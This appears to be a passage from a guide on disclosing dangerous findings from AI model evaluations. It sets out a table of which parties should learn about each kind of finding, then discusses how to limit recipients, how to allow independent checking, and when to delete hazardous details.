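| Dangerous designs pass DNA screening | Makers of screening software, then DNA suppliers | Software makers need test cases, while suppliers need only the fix |
| A drug-discovery model lists toxic molecules | Its developer and others who run similar models | That the misuse is possible, and how easy it was |
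| Several AI models share a flaw | Each affected developer | How to reproduce the flaw on its own model |
| A model can help an amateur make a weapon | Its developer and a designated government agency | How much the model helped, with the answers themselves reserved for specialists who must check them |
| A model reveals someone's address | Its developer | The prompt and the output |
| A customer threatens a named person | The developer's safety team, the police and the victim | The safety team and police need the conversation, while the victim needs to know who made the threat and how to stay safe |

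Jacob Beal, who worked on the DNA screening fixes, describes another way to decide whom to tell in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He and his colleagues reason that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. Telling such people adds little danger, because they could find the weakness themselves. But telling them achieves nothing unless they can help, and they may pass the information to someone less careful.

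Almost any government agency could claim to reduce harm, and an intelligence service might want a dangerous ability for its own use. The evaluator should ask each recipient what it would do with the information, and send only what it needs for that purpose.

Some recipients can help by checking whether the evaluator is right. If only the developer and a few officials see the evidence, a mistaken alarm could lead to restrictions that nobody else can challenge. At least one independent specialist should see enough of the evidence to test the claim, under a secrecy agreement if necessary.

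Occasionally nobody can reduce the harm. The evaluator should then delete the dangerous details, keep a short record of what kind of finding it was, and set a date to reconsider whether anyone can act on a warning. Deleting the details loses very little, because a model that produced them in one night could probably do so again.
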